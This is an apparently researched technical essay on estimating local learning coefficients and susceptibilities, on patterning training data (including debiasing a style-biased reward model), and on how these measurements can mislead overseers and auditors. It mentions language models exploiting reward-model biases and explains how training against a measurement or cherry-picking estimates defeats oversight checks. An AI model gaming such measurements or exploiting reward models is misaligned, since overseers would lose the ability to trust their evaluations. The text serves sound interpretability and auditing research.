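In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a small transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of numbers. The heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers and later divided the numbers between them, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate fell as they did so. It also fell without weight decay, so the fall does not depend on weight decay. But the estimate still fell slightly in a model with only one head, which cannot divide the numbers this way. Part of the fall in the two-head model may therefore have nothing to do with the heads specializing.

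### Three explanations for a mismatch

When the estimate and the network's behavior disagree, sampling error is the first thing to rule out, because the loss surface may not have changed as the estimate suggests. More draws reduce random error, but a bias that changes during training can produce the same false trend in every run. This happened with the digit networks, where the original estimate fell late in training but the noise-corrected estimate rose.

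A second possibility is **a real change in geometry without a change in behavior**. The network may reorganize its weights while computing the same function, which is how Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline in phase 3. The estimate is correct in this case, but it gives an overseer a false alarm.

The third is **a behavioral change that barely affects the training loss**. The network learns something important, but the estimate barely changes because the new behavior affects too little of the data. Suppose the behavior matters for one token in 10,000 and depends on 100 directions in weight space, each with curvature 1,000 on those tokens. Averaged over all the data, each direction's curvature is 0.1. With the settings used for the attention heads, the 100 directions together would add only about 0.7 to the estimate.

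Sampling with only the relevant tokens as data would raise their contribution to about 50. But an overseer looking for unknown behavior usually doesn't know which tokens are relevant. Hoogland and colleagues likewise expect only large changes, such as the ability to learn from context, to show up in the curve for a whole network.

### Controls that tell them apart

Researchers can separate these explanations by repeating the work in different ways.

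| Explanation | New sampler seeds | New sampler settings | New training runs | Runs without the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling error | Bend disappears | Bend disappears | Bends at unrelated times | Bends just as often |
| Sampling bias | Bend remains | Bend moves or disappears | Bend may recur | Bend may appear |
| Geometry without behavior | Bend remains | Bend usually remains | Bend does not follow the behavior | Bend appears |
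| Behavior barely registered by the loss | No bend | No bend | Behavior changes, curve does not | Curves look the same |

Repeated training runs are most informative when the behavior appears at a different step in each. If a skill emerges at step 4,000 in one run and step 9,000 in another, and the bend in the estimate moves with it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the bend stays at the same step, it was more likely caused by something the runs share, such as a change in the learning rate.

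The sampler's settings must stay fixed across checkpoints, but this is not enough, as the example of networks A and B showed. A researcher should therefore compute the whole curve with one choice of settings, then again with a different γ and a smaller step size.

Runs without the transition are the hardest control to design, because whatever prevents the transition may also change the loss. The mouse-and-cheese task offers a way around this, because a network trained only with the cheese in the corner never learns to look for it elsewhere. One could train some networks that way and others on the mixed episodes, then estimate the LLC of both groups using only corner episodes. The sampled loss would then be the same for both groups, so a bend in the LLC curve that appeared only in the second group would be good evidence that the estimate reflected the change in behavior.

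## What happened when such measurements steered training?

Retraining is the most direct practical test of these measurements. A researcher uses sampled weights to predict which training data will push a network towards some goal, changes the data accordingly and trains again. In three studies published in 2026, the networks, including a reward model with 9 billion weights, mostly moved in the intended direction. But a change in the data can move a network in that direction even when the measurements behind it are far from accurate, so these results are weaker evidence of the sampler's accuracy than they seem.

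### From a covariance to a choice of data

The measurements are susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang, Hoogland and Murfet introduced for neural networks in *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility predicts how the average of an observable φ over the localized posterior would change if one training example counted for more. The observable can be any quantity computed from the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark.

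Suppose we move a small share s of the training data's total weight onto an example z, whose loss is ℓ_z(w). This changes the training loss by s(ℓ_z − L_n), which multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nβs(ℓ_z − L_n)), up to normalization. Settings that do better on z than on the average example gain probability. If those settings also tend to have a low φ, the average of φ falls. To first order, it changes by s × nβ × χ_z, where

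χ_z = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L_n)

The covariance is over weights sampled with the original data, so one sampling run predicts the effect of reweighting any example.

In the one-weight example, the training loss is u² plus a constant, and the loss on a number x is (u − x)². If the observable is (u − 1)², moving a share s of the training data's weight onto x shifts the best u from 0 to sx, which changes the observable by about −2sx. The covariance gives the same answer, since χ_x is −4x times the variance of u, and that variance is 1/(2nβ). SGLD with a = 0.05 and batches of 100 made the variance 6.3 times too large. The same error would make every susceptibility 6.3 times too large but leave their signs and ratios correct.

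Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory, point out that the susceptibility is a Bayesian influence function when the observable is the loss on another single example. Classical influence functions estimate the same effect from gradients and the inverse of the curvature matrix, which doesn't exist if some directions are flat. The sampled version needs no inverse. To see how the two are related, suppose the training loss is a bowl with curvature h_i in direction i, and that φ and ℓ_z are roughly linear near w*, with slopes f_i and g_i. Then

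χ_z ≈ −Σ f_i g_i / (nβh_i + γ)

The pull keeps every denominator positive, like the damping term people often add to the classical formula. In directions with curvature well below γ/nβ, the denominator is approximately γ. If nearly all directions are like this, the susceptibility is roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients, which one can compute without sampling.

Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that, with perfect sampling, the susceptibility computed from n examples approaches the value for the true data distribution as nβ grows and β goes to zero. They assume that the loss is analytic in the weights, and they explicitly leave SGLD's bias aside. Their main result, that the difference between the two values goes to zero, doesn't by itself limit the relative error, because in the one-weight example the susceptibility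 also goes to zero, in proportion to 1/nβ.

### Inverting the measurements

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. The researcher chooses a desired change in each observable and solves for a reweighting of the data that should produce it. The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. Since there are usually far more examples than observables, many reweightings would produce the same change to first order, and the pseudo-inverse of the matrix gives the smallest one.

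The pseudo-inverse splits the matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of reweighting with the pattern of responses it produces, and has a strength σ, the size of the response per unit of reweighting. To find the reweighting needed for a target response, the pseudo-inverse divides the target's component along each mode by that mode's σ. If one mode has strength 1 and another 0.02, a target with equal parts of both needs 50 times as much reweighting along the weak mode. Sampling error is also largest relative to the signal in weak modes, so most of the reweighting can go to patterns that are mostly noise.

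More data does not necessarily fix this. If a mode's true strength is exactly zero, its measured strength approaches zero as the estimates improve, and the inverse of that strength grows without limit. An accurate estimate of a matrix can therefore have a very inaccurate pseudo-inverse.

Ridge regularization, the standard remedy, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for the weak mode falls from 50 to 1.9, while the one for the strong mode is 0.99. For any fixed λ, this version converges as the data grow, but its limit undershoots the target along weak modes.

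### Induction heads and brackets

Wang and Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning* in January 2026. They first applied it to the small two-layer language model in which researchers had earlier tracked the formation of induction heads. For each of the 16 attention heads, they used the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary as the observable, and measured the observable's susceptibility to individual tokens in the training text. One mode accounted for about 96% of the variation in these susceptibilities. The second mode accounted for only 2%, but it separated the induction heads and their partners from the other heads. It also separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens.

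Researchers multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly tied to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and more strongly. Unmodified models usually had one induction head, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Because the experiment targeted a single mode, dividing by that mode's strength only changed the overall scale, so the experiment did not test the risk of amplifying noise.

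The results agree with the prediction, but a simple search for pairs that had already occurred in the same text could probably have found similar tokens. If a network gets no credit for continuing repeated sequences, it probably won't learn to do so, however the researcher found the tokens. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

In the second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contained no incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. On the excluded sequences, accuracy is near 1 if the network learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to count.

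According to the free-energy formula, raising the LLC of one solution should make training favor the other. The researchers used the rise in loss around a trained network as the observable. Its average times nβ is the LLC estimate, so its susceptibility shows how an example would change that network's LLC. They measured this susceptibility for 1,024 training sequences on 30 networks. They then averaged the results separately for the three networks with the highest accuracy on the excluded sequences and the three with the lowest, and looked for the sequences on which the two averages differed most.

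Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have numbers of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones as the sequence is read from left to right. The researchers wrote rules to generate more of each type, replaced part of the training data with these sequences, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

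| Added sequences | Intended effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost-nested data worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The almost-equal data were supposed to make counting more complex. They shifted networks in the intended direction, but by making nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a linear prediction. Someone who checked only the final accuracy would have concluded that the theory had worked both times.

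The counts differ by two in both types, but the types had opposite effects, so adding examples that force the network to count precisely can't by itself explain the results. People also did much of the work of turning the measurements into an intervention. For example, the most extreme sequences of the almost-equal type were correctly nested, and the researchers set these aside because they were harder to interpret. The retraining tested a hypothesis about the data that came from the measurements, not the exact reweighting that the pseudo-inverse would have given.

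The individual measurements were probably noisy. With the published settings and plain SGLD, the sampler takes about 1,300 steps to become roughly independent of its starting point along a direction restrained only by the pull. Four chains of 5,000 steps therefore give only about 15 independent draws for estimating a covariance along that direction. Averaging over three networks and looking for a common pattern among extreme sequences would both have reduced the effect of this noise.

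### Removing a style bias from a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, and language models trained against them learn to exploit this.

RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, measures this bias by rewriting each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on Easy items, the same style as the incorrect answer on Normal items, and the less elaborate style on Hard items. A reward model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy items and badly on Hard ones.

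The researchers proceeded as follows.

1. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on Skywork, a public set of preference pairs. In each pair, one answer is marked as better.
2. They sampled weights around the trained model with preconditioned SGLD, using 4 chains of 100 draws spaced 30 steps apart, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000.
3. They computed the susceptibility of the loss on each difficulty level to each of 74,508 training pairs. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours.
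4. They chose a target of +2 for the Easy loss, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, and applied the pseudo-inverse. Each pair's weight was 1 plus a strength α = 250 times its entry in the result.
5. They retrained the model from the start on the reweighted data, with five random seeds.

About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the rejected one, the swap produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the formula prescribes.

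Another experiment used a finer target with 15 observables, one for each difficulty level in each of five prompt categories. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Test | Original data | 3 observables | 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

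With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) on Hard items and fell by 14.0 on Easy items. Accuracy on Normal items, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5. So the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The effect varied a lot between categories. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at about 66%, while in code, Hard accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

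Among comparable methods, SteerRM has the best published result, a gain of 13.2 points on Hard items. It suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Training on more data can work much better than either method. A reward model of similar size trained on 40 million pairs scores 93.5% on Hard items.

### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

The worst side effect was in a safety category of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer rather than refuse. Easy accuracy in this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

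Wang and colleagues suspected the same kind of training pair and found 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had their labels swapped. The retrained model therefore learned from many examples that labeled a short refusal as better than a useful answer.

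To test this explanation, they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The gain on Hard items stayed at about 14 points, and the result on RewardBench 2 did not change. The remaining drop is about as large as the overall fall in Easy accuracy, so it may just reflect the general shift away from rewarding length.

This is one of the most convincing parts of the study because patterning attaches a weight to every training pair, which let the researchers find the pairs that had caused a problem and check their explanation by changing only those. But they started from a failure that had already shown up on the benchmark. They would have missed a similar side effect on behavior that no benchmark covered.

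With 15 observables, Easy accuracy in this category fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. The finer target also changed the data more, swapping the labels of 18% of the pairs. Targeting 15 separate changes probably makes the pseudo-inverse rely more on weak modes, so amplified noise may have contributed to the larger drop on RewardBench 2. The researchers did not test whether ridge regularization would have helped.

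### How accurate were the measurements?

The curvature threshold γ/nβ is about 167. Probably only a small fraction of the directions in a network with 9 billion weights are that steep, so the pull determined how widely the sampled weights spread in nearly all directions.

At 3,000 steps each, the chains were long enough to explore the shallow directions. At the nominal step size of 10⁻⁷, the pull removes 0.25% of a weight's displacement per step, so the influence of its starting point fades in about 400 steps, and a chain lasts 7.5 of these relaxation times. The preconditioner speeds up exploration by dividing each weight's step size by 0.1 plus that weight's typical gradient. If all 9 billion weights had gradients of 0.1, the full gradient would be more than 9,000 long, so most gradients must be far smaller. The preconditioner therefore multiplies the step size by ten for nearly all weights,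 which shortens the relaxation time to about 40 steps. Allowing for a slow start that follows from the published formula, a chain covers about 60 relaxation times.

Because the preconditioner hardly adapts to individual weights at these settings, the bias from its missing correction term should also be small.

Random error is more of a concern. With a relaxation time of 40 steps, the 400 draws estimate a covariance about as precisely as 250 independent draws would, so the standard error of each correlation is about 0.06. Many training pairs probably have weaker correlations than that with any given benchmark loss. If so, their individual weights are mostly noise.

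Batches of 16 pairs add a bias that depends on direction. If gradient noise matches curvature, as it does for a model that reproduces the true distribution of its data, batch noise increases the variance of the sampled weights by about 23% in a direction with curvature 167 and by about 140% in one with curvature 1,000. This bias would change the ratios between susceptibilities, unlike the uniform error in the one-weight example.

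The published averages allow a further check on the estimates. If the estimates were exact, the susceptibilities for any one observable would average to zero over the training set, because giving every pair the same extra weight changes nothing. For Hard chat items, the average over all 74,508 pairs is −0.027, more than a third of the −0.074 average for OffsetBias, a part of the dataset designed to counter style bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the nonzero average to subtracting losses from small batches where the formula calls for the average over the full dataset.

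This offset affects how to interpret the results. Patterning gave below-average weight to Magpie Ultra, a group of 22,624 pairs. Wang and colleagues note that the group's average susceptibilities are mostly negative, and conclude that these pairs generally help the model but help most on Easy items. Subtracting the average over the whole dataset shows that giving these pairs more weight would lower the Easy loss in all five categories and raise the Hard loss in all five, so patterning reduced their weight, as expected.

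### A useful direction needs little accuracy

The successful retraining does not show that the susceptibilities were accurate. The researchers chose α by trying several values, so an error that scaled every susceptibility by the same factor would have made no difference. Errors in individual weights can also cancel, since training uses all the pairs together.

We can treat the actual and ideal reweightings as directions in a space with one dimension per training pair. Suppose there is one observable and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.3. To first order, the actual reweighting still changes the observable in the right direction, with 30% of the effect of an ideal reweighting of the same size, and a larger α can make up the difference. But 91% of its squared length is error. A random direction in 74,508 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.004 with the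 ideal one. The gain on Hard items is therefore good evidence that the weights contained a real signal, but they could still have been mostly noise.

The intervention was also much too large for a linear prediction. The first-order formula multiplies the target by αβ, about 1, so it implies a fall of about 2 in the Hard loss, although a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory predicts only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They also say that SGLD's relationship to the localized posterior is not well understood theoretically.

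The researchers also had no fully held-out test. They used losses on RM-Bench to define the target and accuracy on the same benchmark to measure success. RewardBench 2 uses independent prompts, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and α.

The weights also raised hard accuracy in other models without new measurements, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 2B gained slightly more than the model on which the researchers had measured the susceptibilities, so the method can't depend much on fine details of that model's loss surface. But Llama 3.1 8B gained only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the weights captured only general facts about the data, one would expect them to help Llama more.

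Length was the surface feature most strongly correlated with the weights, but the correlation was only −0.23. To test whether length alone could explain the result, the researchers trained a model with weights based only on the difference in word count between the two answers. Its accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard but fell by 41 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. This shows that patterning did more than apply that particular length rule. However, the researchers tuned patterning but not the length rule, whose strength they set from the spread of the patterning weights. They acknowledge that a different strength might give a better trade-off.

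A comparison with gradients would be more informative. Since the pull dominated most directions, dot products between the gradients of the benchmark losses and those of the training pairs might have given similar weights. Computing them takes roughly as much compute as one pass through the training data, far less than 2,000 GPU-hours. Shuffling the weights among the pairs would be another useful control, since it keeps the number of swapped labels the same but destroys the signal. Repeating the sampling with new seeds and comparing the two sets of weights would also help, because the published standard errors come from five retraining runs with the same weights and so leave out the sampling error in those weights.

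### A prediction about sparse lattices

Hitchcock and colleagues did compare susceptibilities with gradients, using the grid model mentioned earlier. The model learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which each site is either occupied or empty. The researchers made the training grids by filling each site at random, with a fixed probability between 0.35 and 0.60, and kept only those with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top.

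The researchers wanted to know which filling probability would best teach the model to make connected paths. They measured how the expected loss responds to a change in this probability, counting only the contribution from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. This susceptibility was positive throughout the range, and they predicted that sparser grids would make the paths easier to learn.

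Retraining supported the prediction. Models learned path completion faster when trained on data skewed towards sparse grids, and more slowly when trained on denser grids. The researchers gave each model half a grid, let it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. This measure was separate from the loss they had used for the prediction.

Simpler measurements gave less clear guidance. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with the filling probability, and the gradient's size was noisy. The dot product between the gradient of the overall loss and the gradient at critical sites ranked the probabilities consistently, but its sign changed twice while the model learned to form paths. In this experiment γ/nβ was only 0.01, so the training loss shaped the sampled weights in many more directions than in the reward model. Susceptibilities and gradients could therefore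 differ more.

The prediction was only about direction, so a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. It also depended on knowing that critical sites were important. The susceptibility over all sites changed sign near the middle of the range and mainly showed where the model was best calibrated. Once the researchers had identified the critical sites, they could also have counted them. Sparse grids that still contain a path probably have more places where the path has no alternative, and so give the model more examples to learn from.

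## Which failures could mislead an overseer or auditor?

An overseer who acts on many LLC estimates can be misled even when every run looks normal. Sampler errors can hide a real change or produce a false one. Picking the best of many estimates makes it look better than it is, and an accurate estimate can still give no information about the behavior that matters. Adding more chains fixes few of these problems. Repeating some runs with other settings catches many of the sampler's errors, but takes about five times the original sampling compute. Handling the remaining failures requires good records and evidence from outside the sampler.

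### Small error bars around a wrong value

A standard error doesn't include sampling bias, so adding chains can make an interval less trustworthy. If the bias is as large as one standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value 83% of the time. Running four times as many chains halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, which lowers this to 48%. Running sixteen times as many lowers it to 2%. An auditor who watched the interval narrow and R-hat approach 1 would become more confident in the estimate while the interval became less likely to contain the true value.

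Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning sign. For the attention head they used as a test, the only reason for doubt was that the curves at four step sizes disagreed, so an analyst who had tried just one step size would have had no reason to question the result.

Halving the step size is therefore the first check. Another is to run the same sampler on a deep linear network with a known LLC, but this test is limited because the LLC of a deep linear network always equals half the local codimension, the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to stay at a minimum. In other networks the LLC can be lower. For example, the loss w1²w2⁴ from the first section stays at its minimum if either weight is zero, which is one condition, yet its LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. So a sampler can do well on every deep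 linear network without being tested on a minimum this flat.

### Apparent changes that come from the sampler

An estimate can jump because someone unknowingly changed a setting. The usual rule β = 1/log n makes nβ depend on the size of the dataset, so doubling the dataset from one million to two million examples raises nβ from about 72,400 to 137,800. In the one-weight averaging example, with batches of 1,000 and a step size that gives a = 0.01 before the change, the long-run estimate rises from 0.87 to 1.85, although the true LLC stays at 0.5. An overseer who saw this rise might halt training to look for a new capability.

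Re-estimating an old checkpoint with the new settings exposes this error, because the estimate jumps even though the weights are the same. This check doesn't expose a shift caused by batch noise that changes during training, as in the earlier example where the estimate fell by 18% on an unchanged loss surface. To detect such a shift, the overseer should record the variance of the batch gradients at each checkpoint and repeat suspicious estimates with larger batches or smaller steps.

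Random error also produces false alarms if there are enough checkpoints. Among 100 checkpoints with identical complexity, about 4.5 of the 99 estimated changes between consecutive checkpoints will exceed two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors reduces the expected number to about 0.05, but misses more of the small real changes. An overseer should choose the threshold based on the number of comparisons, and re-estimate a flagged checkpoint with new seeds before acting.

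### Comparing models sampled with different settings

Researchers usually tune the sampler separately for each model, which makes estimates from different models hard to compare. Hitchcock and colleagues used nβ = 50 and γ = 0.5 for their grid model, which gives a curvature threshold γ/nβ of 0.01. For their particle model they used nβ = 1,385 and γ = 1, which gives a threshold of about 0.0007. They had no reason to compare the two models' complexity. But if an auditor applied both settings to a single network with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.005, even a perfect sampler would return an estimate of 167 with the grid model's settings and 437 with the particle model's.

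Someone told that the two numbers came from two different models would conclude that one model was 2.6 times as complex as the other. The remedy is to sample both models with the same nβ and γ, repeat this at several values of γ/nβ, and accept a ranking only if it holds at all of them. If the models need different step sizes, each needs its own test for step-size bias.

Sometimes two models share no sampler setting at which both chains are stable, and an auditor should then decline to rank them by estimated complexity. Hitchcock and colleagues note that the need for stable sampling substantially limits the choice of settings, even for checkpoints of one model.

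### Choosing settings and runs after seeing the results

Suppose five choices of settings all give healthy loss traces, and an analyst reports whichever shows the clearest difference between two checkpoints. If each choice has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference from noise alone, and the noise is independent across choices, there is a 23% chance that at least one does. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because people naturally doubt a setting more readily when it gives an unexpected answer.

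Hitchcock and colleagues had a partial safeguard, because the loss traces they used to choose settings did not show the susceptibilities they wanted to measure. The same procedure protects LLC estimates less well, because the level at which the loss trace settles determines the estimate, and anyone who inspects the trace also sees the result. A better safeguard is to tune on checkpoints outside the comparison, or to give the traces to someone who doesn't know which checkpoint each belongs to.

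Discarding failed runs can also bias the estimate. If the two chains with the highest losses out of 20 diverge and the analyst drops them, the average of the rest is too low by about 0.8 standard errors, assuming normally distributed errors. The remaining chains also vary less, so the reported error bar shrinks. The problem is worse when one checkpoint has a steeper loss surface than another and loses more of its chains, because the comparison then reflects which chains were kept. The analyst should report how many chains failed at each checkpoint and rerun all the chains at a step size where none fail.

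### Picking the lowest of many estimates

The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually low partly by luck. If 10 candidate models have the same complexity and their errors are normal and independent, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 standard errors too low. With 100 candidates it is 2.5 standard errors too low, and there is a 90% chance that at least one candidate appears more than two standard errors simpler than it is. A developer who presents only the model with the lowest estimate, with its ordinary error bar, would make an average model look unusually simple.

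Selecting the candidate with the lowest estimate is still useful because candidates do differ in complexity. If their true complexities vary as much as the random errors do, the lowest of 10 estimates will be about 2.2 standard errors below the average, and half of that gap is real. Estimating the selected candidate again with fresh seeds, and reporting only the new estimate, removes the half due to random error.

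Repeating an estimate with fresh seeds doesn't remove a candidate's own bias. Suppose the estimates for 10 equally complex candidates each have a standard error of 2, and their biases vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 15.7 too low, and a fresh estimate of the same candidate will still be about 15.1 too low.

Unfinished training can cause this kind of bias because it lowers the estimate. Someone who chooses the model with the lowest estimate may then be choosing the one furthest from a minimum. Checking the candidates' full-data gradients can help detect this.

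The reward-model study by Wang and colleagues may contain a small case of selection. After trying many targets and strengths, they reported a second promising combination in detail. It raised accuracy on Hard items by 10.8 points in a single training run, but the average gain over five seeds was 9.2 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The gap is about one standard deviation between runs, so chance alone could easily produce it. Still, it shows why a result from a sweep needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

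### When the measurement has shaped the model

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later sorted such failures into several types, and three matter most here. The first is the selection effect just described. In the second, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at the extremes that optimization reaches. In the third, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the measure doesn't change the goal.

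Training a model to pass a test can make a pass weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose 80% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones would pass a test based on sampled weights. If a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed, a pass raises the probability that it is sound to 89%. Now suppose the developer trains with the test as a target, and afterwards 95% of sound models and 70% of flawed ones pass. A pass then raises the probability only to 58%, because flawed models pass much more often, even though the sampler may be just as accurate as before.

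The evidence that lower LLC estimates accompany better generalization comes mostly from networks that weren't trained to have low estimates. The relationship could persist when networks are trained to lower the estimate, but existing experiments don't test this. The bracket experiment gives some reason for caution, because one change to the data moved networks in the right direction but in an unintended way.

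Repairing a model can also weaken a test as evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt category its own target, accuracy on harmless prompts mostly recovered, but the result on RewardBench 2, which was not a target, got worse. Whatever the cause, harmless prompts had become part of the specification, so the good score on them was no longer independent evidence of success.

An auditor should ask for a record of every time the measurement, or the data behind it, was used in training, repairs or model selection. The final judgment should rest on tests that were not used in any of these. Recomputing the same measurement with new seeds would only confirm that training had achieved its target.

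### Behavior that the data rarely show

The estimate depends on the network only through its loss on the chosen data, so a behavior's effect on the loss is weighted by the fraction p of those data that it affects. If the loss has curvature c along some direction on the affected inputs and is flat along it on the rest, that direction contributes half its full amount to the estimate when pc equals γ/(nβ), and less when p is smaller.

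With c = 1,000 and the reward model's settings, the behavior would have to affect a sixth of the data to reach that point. With the settings that Cullen and colleagues used to study grokking, one input in 6,000 would be enough. If the data contains none of the affected inputs, p is zero and no setting helps. A flat curve may therefore mean only that behavior on common inputs hasn't changed, and an overseer could wrongly conclude that nothing important has.

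Even data from the right source can miss rare cases. Hitchcock and colleagues measured the grid model's losses on 4,096 examples. If an input type makes up one in 10,000 cases, a random sample of that size has a 66% chance of missing it entirely.

Their particle model shows that a measurement can also mislead by covering too many weights. They asked how the model's loss would respond if the training data contained more forceful collisions. When they let all the weights vary, this susceptibility stayed flat throughout training. When they let only the attention heads vary, it changed from positive to negative just as the loss on colliding particles fell rapidly. The sign change means the heads went from being worse suited to collision-heavy data to being better suited to it. The researchers knew to test the heads separately because only attention passes information between particles in this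 model. An overseer who watched only the whole-model curve would have missed a capability that a direct test showed clearly.

Recording the loss separately for many kinds of input along the same chains is a useful check. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that such extra observables add little computation when sampling takes up most of it. The check helps only with inputs that someone thought to include, and looking at 50 kinds of input brings back the problem of chance findings.

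### Low complexity mistaken for safety

Even an exact LLC would not be a safety score. For networks that learn addition modulo 53, the formula that Cullen and colleagues derived gives an LLC of 40,448 with 512 hidden units and 80,896 with 1,024. In their experiments, networks of every width eventually learned the general rule, so a lower LLC in this case only means that the network is narrower.

The formula for a memorizing solution early in training gives at most 27,136 for the wider network, a third of the value for the general solution. The formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out most of the weights, which means the lower value doesn't show that memorizing is simpler. But an auditor who compared the two values directly would rank the network that had failed to learn the rule as simpler.

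The estimates looked more encouraging when tracked over the course of training. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimate peaked and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples rose. After accuracy leveled off, the network kept getting simpler by this estimate, even though the sum of curvatures, a measure of sharpness, started to rise.

The transformer trained on linear regression is a clearer warning, because its estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) fell sharply while it got worse on unusually large inputs. Anyone who wants to use low complexity as evidence of safety should first train matched networks with and without the fault, and check that the estimate distinguishes them. Without this test, a low estimate supports at most a claim about the geometry of the loss on the sampled data.

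### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that further training made a model simpler, and gives LLC estimates of 411 for the earlier checkpoint and 389 for the later one. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each estimate has a standard error of 3, so their difference of 22 has a standard error of 4.2. The chains agree, the traces are level, and both runs used the same settings. Taken at face value, the 95% interval for the difference is 14 to 30, and the auditor would accept the claim.

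The auditor then asks how large a bias would overturn the result. The interval would reach zero if the sampler inflated the earlier estimate by about 14 more than the later one, which is only 3.5% of the estimates. Using identical sampler settings for both estimates doesn't rule out such a gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain and preconditioned SGLD on small linear networks, keeping one step size throughout for each sampler, and both still exaggerated how much simpler the more degenerate networks were.

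Batch noise is one plausible cause in this audit. This example assumes that the loss is a bowl whose directions all behave alike, with a = 0.05. Batch noise might inflate the earlier estimate by 10% and the later one by only 4%, because the model now fits individual examples better and its gradients vary less. Finite steps inflate both by a further 5%. Without these biases, both estimates would be about 355, so the entire reported difference could come from the sampler.

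The auditor can test this explanation without knowing the noise, by asking for both runs again with half the step size and twice as many steps. If the explanation is right, the expected results are:

| Step size | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 411 | 389 | 22 | 4.2 |
| Half | 382 | 371 | 11 | 4.2 |
| Extrapolated to zero | 353 | 353 | 0 | 9.5 |

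The difference halves along with the step size, which a real difference in complexity would not do. The data therefore no longer show that the later checkpoint is simpler, or that the checkpoints differ at all. Complexity could still have changed by 5% in either direction, because extrapolation more than doubles the standard error and the 95% interval runs from about −19 to 19. Getting back to the original precision would take about five times as many draws at both step sizes.

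### Visible and silent failures

Defenders of current practice can reasonably answer some of these criticisms by arguing that a sampler may sometimes fail as long as the analyst notices. For example, when the steps were too large for the attention head, preconditioned SGLD returned an error value, which nobody could mistake for a measurement.

Some failures of preconditioned SGLD are visible in the loss trace, which is a good reason to prefer it over a sampler of similar accuracy whose failures are hidden. An auditor can therefore use a simple rule and reject any report without complete loss traces. But steps that are too small give no such warning, and any errors that remain after the visible failures are screened out will be ones the traces don't show. Loss traces also can't reveal that the developer compared 100 candidates, trained against the measurement, or left important inputs out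 of the data.

### A minimum report and its cost

An auditor could reasonably require the items below. The last column gives the extra sampling in multiples of the original run.

| Item | Failure it can catch | Extra sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler, step size, nβ, γ, batch size, chain lengths, baseline and software version | Comparison across different settings | None |
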